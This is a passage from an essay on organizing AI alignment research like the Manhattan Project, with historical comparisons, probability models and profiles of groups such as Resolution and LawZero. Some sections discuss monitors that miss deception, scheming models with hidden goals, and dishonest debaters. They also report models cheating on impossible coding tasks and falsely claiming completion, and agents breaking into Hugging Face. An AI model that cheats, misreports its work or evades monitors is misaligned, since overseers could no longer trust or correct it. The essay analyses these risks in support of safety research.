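The project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944. Wellerstein (2013) estimates in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* that, because of high turnover, about half a million people, or one in every 250 Americans, worked on the bomb during the war. At the peak, at most a couple of thousand people worked at Los Alamos and its related sites.

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending at $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, or more than $21 billion in 1996 dollars. Oak Ridge accounted for 63% of this and the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, for 21%. Los Alamos and the separate research and development budget together accounted for less than 8%.

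Some of the Manhattan Project's research belongs in Pasteur's quadrant. Smyth described the plutonium problems at the Chicago laboratory as "whole fields of investigation" that people could have studied for years. The laboratory's scientists chose the ones most likely to give useful results quickly, while also looking for general principles. But most of the project's money went to building and running factories, because physicists could already tell the engineers which materials to make.

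Nobody can give engineers a similar order for alignment. A government could hire more researchers, but it couldn't spend most of $20 billion on production until someone knew what to produce. The best candidate for an alignment factory is a data center full of AIs doing alignment research. If Leike is right that people need only build a model they can trust to do this research, a government could buy the computing power to run huge numbers of copies. But checking whether the copies' work was correct would be much harder than measuring how much uranium-235 was in a sample, as chemists could at Oak Ridge.

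### When several routes share an assumption

Suppose that each of n routes has a chance p of working, and that the success or failure of one has no effect on the others. The chance that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If four independent routes each have a 0.3 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 0.76. A fifth route would raise this only to 0.83. Economists at RAND, a research organization that worked for the Air Force, concluded in the 1950s that the benefit of adding routes falls quickly after three or four.

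The chance that at least one route works is lower if all four depend on the same premise. Suppose the premise has a 0.5 chance of being true, and each route has a 0.6 chance of working if it is true and no chance if it is false. Each route still has a 0.3 chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁴), or about 0.49.

| Number of routes | Chance that one works, if independent | Chance that one works, with the shared premise |
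|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

With the shared premise, adding routes can't raise the chance of success above 0.5. The routes to an atomic bomb also shared premises, since they all required a fast chain reaction in an amount of material an airplane could carry. By late 1942 physicists had good reason to believe this was possible, so relying on it reduced their chance of success only a little.

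Many alignment agendas assume that findings about today's neural networks will apply to much more capable systems. Training models from human feedback, looking for features with sparse autoencoders and studying how training data shapes a network are very different methods, but their results could all become much less useful if future systems work differently. Many safeguards also rely on people, or AI systems that people trust, recognizing bad behavior. Hubinger's worry about models whose work is too complex to check therefore applies to many approaches.

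Agent foundations doesn't depend on the future of neural networks. If a funder supports the four routes that share the premise with a 0.5 chance of being true, adding another route with the same premise and the same odds would raise the chance of success by less than 1 percentage point. Adding agent foundations instead would raise it by 5 points, even if agent foundations had only a 0.1 chance of success.

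This conclusion depends heavily on how doubtful the premise is. If the premise has a 0.9 chance of being true and each route still has a 0.3 chance overall, the chance that at least one of the four routes works is 0.72. Another route like them would now add 6 percentage points, and agent foundations would add only 3. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and researchers who disagree about whether current findings will carry over will also disagree about which calculation is closer to the truth. A funder can still ask each applicant what would have to be true for her work to help, then check how many other grants depend on the same assumption.

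The formula also leaves out the option that saved the uranium bomb, which was to combine methods that were inadequate alone. Alignment researchers can do this too. If two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and their misses are independent, only 1% get past both. But if both miss the same kind of deception, the second may add almost nothing. Combining methods was easier at Oak Ridge because every plant took in uranium and put out slightly richer uranium.

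The calculation also holds only if people can tell which route has worked. The physicists were so unsure about implosion that Groves reluctantly let them use up precious plutonium to test it on July 16, 1945. The explosion, equal to about 20,000 tons of TNT, showed that it worked. But a lab that chose the wrong alignment method might get good results in every test and discover the mistake only after giving a very capable model real power.

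### The War on Cancer

In December 1969 campaigners led by the philanthropist Mary Lasker bought a full-page newspaper advertisement headlined "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer." The next year Congress resolved that the country should conquer cancer by 1976, its two-hundredth birthday. In January 1971 President Nixon called for "the same kind of concentrated effort that split the atom", and that December he signed the National Cancer Act.

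The campaigners had some reason for hope because drug combinations had begun to cure children with leukemia. But biologists did not know what turned a normal cell into a cancerous one. Many suspected viruses, and the National Cancer Institute had been spending heavily to find them since 1964. The molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman compared an all-out effort to cure cancer to trying to land on the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. MIRI later made a similar comparison about alignment in its dialogue about rockets.

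Nobody had conquered cancer by 1976, when Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues reported that a cancer gene carried by a chicken virus had a close relative in the cells of healthy birds. This suggested that cancer could begin with damage to a cell's own genes, and led to a new understanding of the disease. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer continued to rise until 1991.

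The cancer death rate has since fallen by about a third. Much of the fall came from people giving up smoking and from earlier detection, so the research program doesn't account for all of it. The government more than tripled the National Cancer Institute's budget within about five years and paid for treatment centers, clinical trials and a great deal of basic biology. By the end of the 1970s doctors could cure most men with advanced testicular cancer. In 2001 regulators approved imatinib, a pill that blocks the abnormal protein behind one kind of leukemia and has given most patients with that disease many more years of life. Viruses turned out to explain only a minority of human cancers, but the search for them produced methods that helped scientists identify the virus that causes AIDS.

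The War on Cancer is an imperfect test of a mission program because scientists had resisted central direction and much of the money went to projects that researchers proposed themselves. It does show that heavy government spending can achieve a lot on a problem whose basic science is unsettled, though not on schedule. Much of the benefit came from discoveries that the campaigners of 1969 could not have planned for. Similar progress in alignment would be very valuable over fifty years, but it might be too slow if AI passes human level in five. Doctors could also save some patients long before they understood most cancers, whereas a single failure with a superintelligent system might be irreversible.

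### Building AI or aligning it?

Most official talk of a new Manhattan Project has been about building powerful AI. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation of a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* reports that President Trump's November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission also invoked the wartime project, but the order's purpose was to speed up scientific discovery. Such a program could fully succeed without making AI more likely to do what people intend.

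Samuel Hammond's proposal, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), combined the two aims. He wanted the government to:

- bring the leading companies together to disclose their plans and agree on safety rules
- build secure data centers with no connection to outside networks
- make the companies collaborate on alignment and test risky models in those data centers
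- let outside scientists study the inner workings of large models
- train models for the government's own use

Hammond also wanted the government to train models "far more powerful than what is currently economical" for companies, so that researchers could find dangerous behavior years before anyone sold such a model. He admitted that this might create a superintelligence by accident, but preferred to take that risk under controlled conditions. His plan relied on the government outspending the companies. He put the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million and that of the original Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's money. The government has probably lost this advantage, since two years later Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, expected that training one model might cost as much as $100 billion by 2027. Hammond's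 idea of giving outside scientists access to large models is now the stronger proposal, because it would let them check the companies' claims without anyone building a more dangerous model.

In *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, a 2022 online post, Chris van Merwijk imagined a project meant from the start to produce aligned AI. In his scenario, leading scientists recognize the danger only a few months or years before somebody builds AI with general human abilities. A government or other funder then provides tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, and dozens of the best researchers join. Van Merwijk did not argue that this was likely or desirable. He doubted that even 40 excellent, highly motivated scientists could succeed in a few years, because they would have no roadmap and would not agree on what the problem was. He concluded that researchers should work on a roadmap and a shared understanding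 of the problem in advance, so that a later project would have something to scale up.

In the comments on the post, one commenter argued that the atomic scientists had needed only two unknown numbers, the critical mass of uranium-235 and the rate at which they could separate it. Dividing the first by the second would give the time needed to make a bomb. If the critical mass was uncertain by a factor of ten, the bomb might take anywhere from one to ten years. This argument makes the project look easier than it was, because the separation rate depended on plants that didn't work properly until the leaders combined them. But the commenter and van Merwijk were right to agree that the theory of the bomb in 1942 was far ahead of the theory of alignment, since nobody can make a similar calculation of how long alignment will take.

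Some more recent efforts are closer to the preparation van Merwijk wanted than to the Manhattan Project itself. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is a nonprofit that brings together cryptographers and other researchers to define safety precisely and prove what is achievable under stated assumptions. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), the American government's new Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risks, including whether people can control models, at its first meeting in October 2026. The report might lead to a research program, but much more would be needed to create one.

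### Is alignment the kind of thing a project can finish?

The philosophers Friederich and Dung, in a 2026 article in *Mind & Language*, object to what they call the "Manhattan project framing" of alignment. They say people who talk of solving the alignment problem often make one or more of five assumptions:

- a system is either aligned or it isn't
- alignment is a natural kind, a real category in the world like a chemical element
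- the problem is mainly technical and scientific
- people can realistically solve it
- researchers can define it clearly enough to measure it

Friederich and Dung argue that each of these may be false, and that the framing may encourage society to develop and deploy AI faster than is responsible. This could happen even if nobody starts such a project, because a government that expects a technical solution soon has less reason to slow AI down.

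The atomic bomb came close to meeting all five assumptions. It either exploded or fizzled, fission followed the same laws everywhere, and the hardest obstacles were in physics and engineering. Alignment fits them less well. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, distinguishes three concepts of alignment in the research literature and argues that a realistic measure could promote one while setting back another. For example, training a model to follow its user's instructions more faithfully might make it less willing to refuse a harmful request. A project director would have to choose between such goals, and more physics-style expertise wouldn't settle the choice.

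Großmann (2026) goes further in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, arguing that human values are not stable enough to give alignment a clear definition, that any definition concrete enough to work with leads to an unsolvable problem, and that even a solution might not prevent much of the harm. Several systems that each do what their users want could still cause a disaster together, just as traders following sensible rules can cause a market crash. That is a good reason to study more than individual models, but individual models still matter, since a society of people and AI systems would surely be safer if fewer of the systems deceived people.

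*Why Solving Alignment Is Likely a Category Mistake*, an essay on a forum for effective altruism, compares trying to solve alignment to expecting one research paper to explain how to achieve permanent marital bliss. A commenter replied that a system able to keep managing such a problem well would count as a solution. That seems right, and it suggests an answer to part of Friederich and Dung's objection. A government could give a project a limited goal, such as developing a method that detects a certain kind of deception in models not used to develop it, without claiming that success would solve alignment. The project would then be less like the Manhattan Project and more like a large DARPA program.

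### Racing and secrecy

Chessen and Martell warn that a secret, military project to build AI would concentrate power, make the public distrust AI and push the United States into a race that China might win. They prefer the Apollo program as a model because it was public and run by civilians, but the program they propose would still build AI and spread its use, with safety research as one of several parts.

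These warnings apply less to a project that only does alignment research. Groves had to keep the bomb's design from Germany, but an American lab usually has reason to want Chinese labs to use good alignment methods too. Such a project could publish most of its results and withhold those that would also make AI more capable. If it began to train its own frontier models, as Hammond proposed, other countries would have trouble distinguishing it from a project to build AI and might speed up their own work in response.

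Gosling observes that secrecy let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary peacetime politics, and he could spend freely as long as the president supported him. Within Los Alamos, however, Oppenheimer held a weekly meeting where scientists could discuss the whole project, because they worked better when they knew how their own part fitted in. An alignment project would need at least that much openness, and would also benefit from outside critics. Manhattan Project researchers could check whether implosion worked with a test explosion, but for many alignment claims the best available check is for people with different assumptions to look for mistakes.

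A government today would also have less control than Groves did. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, notes that governments can no longer monopolize AI as they could fission. The Army paid for the bomb and was ready to use it, but an alignment project would depend on private companies to adopt its results, as a DARPA-style program does.

The Manhattan Project's leaders were racing against a German bomb that was never close to completion. Gosling writes that Allied fears lasted until an intelligence mission in 1944 showed how little the Germans had achieved, and by then the Americans had built most of their factories. Work continued, and in August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. Fear of a rival can therefore keep a project going after the rival has dropped out, and a large organization may find new reasons to complete its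 project. The head of an alignment project might have to report, after years of work and billions of dollars, that no method was good enough for the next generation of AI. She would need the independence to say so in public, and the government would need to be willing to hold that generation back.

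## What does a short deadline do to the value of fundamental research?

Unless someone holds back the next generation of AI, alignment researchers have to finish their work before it arrives. A deadline lowers the value of any research that might miss it. Fundamental research is especially at risk of missing it, because researchers have to make a discovery first and then turn it into something others can use.

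### From discovery to use

The economist Edwin Mansfield asked 76 large American companies how many of the products and processes they introduced between 1975 and 1985 had depended on recent academic research. In *Academic Research and Industrial Innovation* (1991), he reported that about a tenth had, with an average delay of about seven years between the research and its first commercial use. But Mansfield defined "recent" as within 15 years, and this limit, like Project Hindsight's, excluded the longest delays.

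*Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis et al., 2008) set no such limit and found a longer delay. It started from very highly cited clinical studies and traced each treatment back to its first description or patent. The median gap was 24 years, and a quarter of the gaps were longer than 44 years. Both studies looked only at successes, but most promising findings never reach wide use, as the 101 medical articles showed.

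AI research can be put to use within a few years. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published their method of training AI from people's judgments in 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT, which relied on it, five years later. But engineers could try that method immediately, whereas they needed more than forty years to find practical codes that came close to Shannon's limit for reliable communication.

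### Penicillin

Part of any delay between a discovery and its use is time when nobody is funding the next step, and a crisis can remove that part. In 1929 Alexander Fleming reported that a mold produced a substance that stopped bacteria from growing. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain's laboratory at Oxford purified it ten years later (Gross and Sampat, 2022, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*). Florey could not get enough made in wartime Britain even to test it on people, so in 1941 he asked the Americans for help and got it from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the wartime agency that Vannevar Bush ran.

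People knew how to grow the mold that makes penicillin, but not how to synthesize the drug. A government farm laboratory worked on getting more penicillin out of each batch, and drug companies worked on production. OSRD persuaded reluctant companies to take part, passed information between them and negotiated waivers from antitrust law. It gave hospitals free penicillin in exchange for detailed case reports, which eventually covered more than 10,000 patients.

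Gross and Sampat's production figures suggest that there was enough penicillin for troops and civilians by 1944, not by 1943 as they write. Treating one patient took about a million units. Companies made 425 million units in December 1943, enough for about 425 people, and 117.5 billion in June 1944, enough for more than 100,000. Penicillin therefore took about 15 years to get from discovery to large-scale use, and only the last three came after Florey's trip.

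OSRD also backed an effort to make penicillin by chemical synthesis. Some scientists promised results within months, but they had not succeeded by the time the mold was producing enough, and OSRD shut the program down. The program may have discouraged investment in fermentation, since some companies reportedly hesitated to build plants that synthetic penicillin might make worthless. But it also helped chemists develop important new penicillins in the 1950s.

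The search for a malaria drug shows the effect of a deadline more clearly. OSRD supported research or testing on more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. The best result, chloroquine, transformed malaria treatment after the war but came too late to help during it. In 1943, researchers established that atabrine, an older drug that soldiers disliked for its side effects, was safe and effective. The army used it instead, and malaria cases had dropped sharply by 1944.

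### What the wartime office could draw on

OSRD deliberately avoided most fundamental research. James Conant, one of its leaders, thought basic research should be done before a crisis. During a crisis, he wrote, "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account." Much of the physics behind radar, the agency's largest program, was well known before the war. The main exception was nuclear fission, where the possible benefit was so large that OSRD funded fundamental research without knowing when the work would be finished.

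OSRD stayed close to the people who would use its results. Bush recalled that most worthwhile programs began where specialists met officers who knew the problem in the field. OSRD also sent scientists to the front with new equipment, because military testers often misused it or drew the wrong conclusions. Its contracts typically ran about six months, with an informal understanding that good work would continue. They stated the goal in general terms and left the method to the researcher.

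Gross and Sampat warn that some of this history comes from participants with their own policy aims. OSRD also had advantages that an alignment program would lack, including an almost unlimited budget and a military that wanted its products.

The most important difference is how much science already exists. An OSRD for alignment could draw on a lot of existing knowledge about monitoring models, detecting bad behavior with linear probes and securing computers, but much less about predicting how training generalizes. Gaps like this were one reason Bush wanted the government to fund basic research in peacetime.

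### A model of the deadline

A simple model can illustrate the choice between a slow theory and a quick fix. The numbers are invented. Suppose a line of research takes m years on average and, until it succeeds, is equally likely to succeed in any given month. Its chance of finishing within D years is:

1 − e^(−D/m)

With three years left, a theory that takes ten years on average has a 26% chance of being ready in time, while a fix that takes two years on average has a 78% chance. A funder who can afford only one should choose the theory only if it would be worth at least about three times as much as the fix.

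A finished result also has to reach the people who train models. If this takes t years, researchers have only D − t years for the research.

| Assumption, with three years left | Chance for the theory | Chance for the fix | How many times as much the theory must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer delay | 0.26 | 0.78 | 3.0 |
| Transfer takes one year for both | 0.18 | 0.63 | 3.5 |
| Transfer takes two years for the theory, six months for the fix | 0.10 | 0.71 | 7.5 |
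| Research three times faster, no transfer delay | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.7 |
| Research three times faster, one-year transfer for both | 0.45 | 0.95 | 2.1 |
| Research three times faster, unequal transfer as above | 0.26 | 0.98 | 3.8 |

If fundamental and applied results take equally long to reach practice, the delay makes only a modest difference. Unequal delays matter much more, and they are realistic, since Google DeepMind can update Gemini's outside filters more easily than the model itself. A funder who wants theory to arrive in time might therefore do as much good by reducing the time it takes to put theory into practice as by speeding up the research.

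Nobody knows the deadline, and this uncertainty favors the theory. If researchers are equally likely to have three years or fifteen, the theory has a 52% chance of being ready in time and the fix has an 89% chance. The theory then has to be worth only about 1.7 times as much as the fix to have the same expected value.

The formula can overstate the chance that slow research will finish in time, because it assumes that a single lucky insight could solve a ten-year problem. Suppose the theory instead needs five discoveries in a row, each taking two years on average. The chance of making all five within three years is about 0.02, but the chance of making the first is 0.78, the same as for the fix. Whether to start a long project close to a deadline therefore depends heavily on whether its early results would be useful by themselves. Pasteur's early results were useful, since he could preserve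 wine with heat long before he made a vaccine.

The model also assumes that a fix keeps its value. If a fix has only a one in three chance of still working on the more capable systems that matter, the theory only needs to be worth as much as a fix that lasts. Hubinger would probably say the chance is low for many of today's methods. Shah expects to keep finding and fixing new problems as models change, which makes a short-lived fix less of a loss. A theory can fail on later systems too, but a good one should at least help people predict when a fix will stop working.

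### Does AI shorten the slow route?

Faster research helps the theory more than the fix, because the fix would probably have been ready anyway. But the table's deadline stays at three years while research speeds up. If AI also makes capability research three times faster, a system that was three years away will arrive in one. The theory then has to be worth three times as much as the fix again if there is no transfer delay, and neither will be ready in time if transfer takes a year.

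Companies' own evidence on how much AI speeds up AI development is mixed. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. Both statements could be true if AI contributes a lot but further gains are getting harder to find.

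METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found a clearer speed-up at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders cannot check how METR reached the estimate.

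AI can speed up a lab without being able to run a research project from start to finish. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to discover a new training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the human technique's gains.

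AI has made some slow research in mathematics much faster. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve and which many other results in computer science had relied on. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that a Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. In November, a start-up called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Its system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider. P versus NP, the problem at the hard end of Olah's scale, was still open in early December.

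These results are as fundamental as Shannon's, so fundamental research isn't always the slower option. But they were stated exactly, and a computer could check the proofs. Kapoor and colleagues note that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research also use tasks where success is easy to verify, which is where AI has improved fastest. Those tests may therefore be weak evidence about research whose results are hard to judge.

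Some alignment theory could benefit in the same way as mathematics. A researcher could ask an AI to prove that, under stated assumptions, ordinary training favors the same solutions as the idealized learner in singular learning theory. She would still have to decide whether the assumptions hold for a real language model. Deconfusion is even harder to delegate to an AI, because much of the work is finding a statement worth proving.

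### Research that people can't check

The most detailed argument that AI will not simply take over slow, fundamental research comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to align the next. Before using a new generation, people need a reliable estimate of the chance that it is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden goal. The paper argues that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the agents wants to sabotage the research.

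Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree about what counts as a good answer. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as telling whether a photograph contains a bus, which anyone can do without a precise definition of a bus. The dangerous tasks are those that people systematically misjudge, and two of them are central to alignment.

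One problem is deciding what an experiment on today's models implies about a system nobody can safely test. A second is combining many pieces of evidence, which carries the same risk as pursuing research routes that share a premise. Ten studies may all suggest that a new model is safe, but all ten can be wrong if they rely on the same false assumption.

People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect that AI's would be harder to find:

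- Developers train agents on human approval, which removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- Agents can make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested.
- Copies of one model share the same blind spots.
- Agents can produce more research than people have time to review carefully.
- An argument about superintelligence may use concepts that no person can follow.

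This is mostly an argument about future research, but current models supply some evidence. The paper cites tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples that it had finished. Reviewers can still catch many such errors fairly easily. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the errors that reviewers missed, as they eventually did with the nineteenth-century belief that light traveled through an invisible "aether". In alignment, people might discover such an error only after deploying a dangerous system.

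Anthropic succeeded in having Claude fix ten known alignment failures, but this doesn't answer the argument, because researchers could measure all ten. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) acknowledges that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. It also did not test whether the fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks.

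Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to get trustworthy work from agents on tasks people judge badly. Developers could break a task into parts that people can judge, but existing methods handle evidence with shared assumptions poorly. Or they could train agents on similar tasks that are easier to check, such as predicting the results of alignment experiments, and rely on the skill carrying over. To know whether it had, they would need either a way to judge the harder task or a good understanding of how training generalizes. Many people hope AI will supply that understanding, but developers may need part of it before they can trust AI to find the rest. Research on generalization is therefore more urgent than the simple model suggests.

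Automation also changes how much a researcher adds by choosing one kind of work over another. Suppose AI agents have a 0.9 chance of producing a fix in time without her, and her help would raise it to 0.95, so she adds 0.05. If nobody else, human or AI, would produce the theory, she adds 0.26 by working on it, so she should choose the theory even if it is worth only a quarter as much as the fix. This reverses the original result, but only for theory that AI can't produce alone. If an AI could prove a conjecture in three days, she would add little by spending two years on it.

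She would probably add more by working out which conjecture matters, or whether a test on today's models is informative about future ones. People are unreliable at such questions, as the history of the aether shows, but two copies of an AI are more likely to share mistakes than a person and an AI are. If she and the agents reach the same conclusion separately, that is better evidence than agreement among ten copies of one model.

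## Which arrangements are alignment researchers building now, and what does each suit?

When a researcher works out which questions matter and uses AI agents to help answer them, both the researcher and the agents need funding. Resolution, the nonprofit that launched in June 2026, wants to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and spend heavily on agents. Its founders came from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, which ran the Alignment Project, and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory to alignment. Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, held the same post at the Institute and previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Daniel Murfet, one of the two researchers behind the bracket experiment, left a tenured job in mathematics to work on alignment.

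In July the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, several times what the Alignment Project gave out. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, 2026). According to Resolution, $108 million is certain, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the work needs. Resolution plans to run small and medium-sized experiments but no large training runs.

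### Several bets under one roof

Before anyone trains a superintelligence, Resolution wants good reasons to expect that it will behave well outside tests. Irving explained the need for this to 80,000 Hours with a hypothetical example, in which each new generation of AI beyond human level has a 20% chance of being less capable than its developers wanted and a 20% chance of being misaligned. Developers would notice a weak model and train another, but a misaligned one might take over before they could correct it. At those odds, a lab that trained three such generations would have only about a 51% chance of avoiding a misaligned one.

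Resolution hopes to find these reasons partly in a better science of how networks learn and partly in mathematical guarantees. Such a guarantee would be a proof that, under a certain training procedure, the chance of unsafe behavior becomes tolerably low given enough training time and data. Theorists have proved such results for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution intends to prove them for neural networks under simplifying assumptions, then change how people train real models so that the assumptions are closer to true.

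Its founders don't think any one approach is highly likely to succeed, so they want to pursue several together. One is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise AI whose work they can't check alone. In one such method, debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges. Beth Barnes, then Irving's colleague at OpenAI, tested debate by having people argue about physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that the honest debater suspected a flaw but couldn't find it. Irving says nobody has a good solution to this problem.

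A theory of which heuristics neural networks tend to learn might show when AIs will produce arguments like that. Debate theorists and learning theorists could therefore help each other, and Resolution expects them to do so faster in one organization. If superintelligence were three years away, separate groups that exchanged ideas every six months would do so six times before it arrived.

A handful of research directors will choose their own questions, hire their own staff and report to Irving. This resembles Bell Labs, where managers influenced research mostly through hiring. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he would keep funding several areas even if one looked best and time was short. He expects diminishing returns from spending more on computing in one area, and he thinks people may still be arguing about timelines a week before somebody trains a superintelligence.

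The research areas in the portfolio are probably less varied than they look, because most could lose much of their value if future AI learns very differently from today's. Irving hopes for theories that don't depend on a network's design, much as engineers can calculate the load on a steel beam without modeling its atoms. If such theories can be found, the areas will share this weakness less.

Resolution gives two reasons for not joining a lab. If it finds only obstacles to alignment, it can say so more forcefully from outside. It also thinks safety research at the labs has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and that anyone who joined to try something else would end up doing urgent work instead. It admits that the same could happen to its own staff. Having no product to release should help an institute avoid this, but people who expect superintelligence in two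 or three years will be tempted to do urgent work wherever they are.

Resolution also admits that experienced researchers are scarce and that it may take them from other new organizations. It doesn't plan to hire people who need much mentoring, so it will do little to relieve the shortage. It intends to partly make up for this by publishing quickly and passing on a small part of its grant to other groups. But some of its funding depends on hiring, which gives it a further reason to recruit fast.

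### The first months

Resolution's first widely reported result is a computer-checkable proof of a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka published in 1964. Hironaka showed that mathematicians can replace a shape that has sharp points or crosses itself with a smooth one in a controlled way, and Watanabe's singular learning theory relies on this theorem. A researcher at Resolution and a group of AI agents wrote a 112-page plan based on the literature, and then a lead agent directed others in turning the proof into code. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) reports that this took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 and produced some 600,000 lines of code. Resolution has since used the code to extend parts of singular learning theory.

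The Hironaka project cost less than a thousandth of the grant, so Resolution can afford many like it. But the agents had a correct theorem and a published proof to follow. Irving and his colleagues say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and the project did not test whether agents can help with that.

The most basic criticism came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, who debated Irving at a conference in August. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions", and Irving indicated strong disagreement. If Yudkowsky is right, the best Resolution could do is show people why they should stop. Irving does want Resolution to treat obstacles as results, and he points out that complexity theorists celebrate three theorems showing why whole families of methods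 can't settle P versus NP. But those theorems are about exactly defined methods. An obstacle in a simplified model of training might not exist in a real network, and a lab that wanted to continue could easily dismiss it on those grounds.

Resolution also depends more on the AI companies' fortunes than on their managers. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, the nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood too, and the next wave of such funding depends on AI companies going public. Anthropic has since done so. Resolution hopes that OpenAI's charitable foundation and people who grew rich from Anthropic will fund its later growth. These donors may be sincere, but they will have less to give if investors lose faith in AI. If Resolution called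 for a halt to AI development, that halt could shrink its own funding.

### One design, one tool or a shared laboratory

LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025 with about $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, is built around a single idea. Bengio, in *Introducing LawZero*, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. It would treat what people write as evidence about the world and the writer, not as truth or as behavior to imitate, and would estimate the probability of one statement given others. Companies could use it to check an AI agent:

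block the action if P(harm, given the action and the situation) > limit

If the limit were 1 in 1,000 and the Scientist AI estimated a 1 in 200 chance of harm, it would block the action. A company could install this check outside its main model. However, somebody has to define harm, and the probabilities have to be accurate for actions unlike any in the training data, so LawZero's approach also depends on how well training generalizes. A checker that can assess a very capable agent's plans might also take a lot of compute to run on every action.

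A focused research organization is a nonprofit team that exists for a limited time to reach one technical goal, usually a tool or a dataset. The goal is too large for a university laboratory and not profitable enough for a start-up. The team typically has at most a few dozen people, tens of millions of dollars and about five years. The Lean FRO, for example, started in 2023 to improve Lean, the proof checker that Resolution's agents used for Hironaka's theorem. That goal suits a focused research organization because many people need a better proof checker and can readily tell whether they have one. A goal like "solving generalization" does not suit one, because nobody would know after five years whether the team had succeeded.

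*Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* follows the 2024 proposal about safety cases and trading zones with a much larger plan. The plan is based on CERN, the European physics laboratory, where scientists from many countries share machines that none of them could afford alone. A CERN for AI would give researchers from many fields computing power and some access to companies' models and data. They would apply to run experiments, and the laboratory would check that each was relevant to safety. The aim is to build a basic science of AI safety, with a common purpose broad enough to allow many approaches.

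The proposal starts with small collaborations rather than a laboratory, so it sets no budget or staff numbers. A few theorists and engineers might, for example, work on one assumption in a safety case. As these groups multiply and learn each other's terms, they could join into larger ones and eventually ask governments for money together. If one group produced a promising result, a focused research organization could develop it faster.

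This would avoid fixing one definition of alignment too early, but it would probably be slow. The proposal concedes that universities are unlikely to organize this way at present. Large shared projects have also caused disputes among physicists. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant American particle accelerator, after its costs had risen and physicists in other fields had testified that it would take money from their work. According to the proposal, companies would share models because they would gain from the research, but they may see more risk than benefit in letting hundreds of outsiders use their best systems. The small collaborations are worth having even if the laboratory is never built.

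### Five arrangements compared

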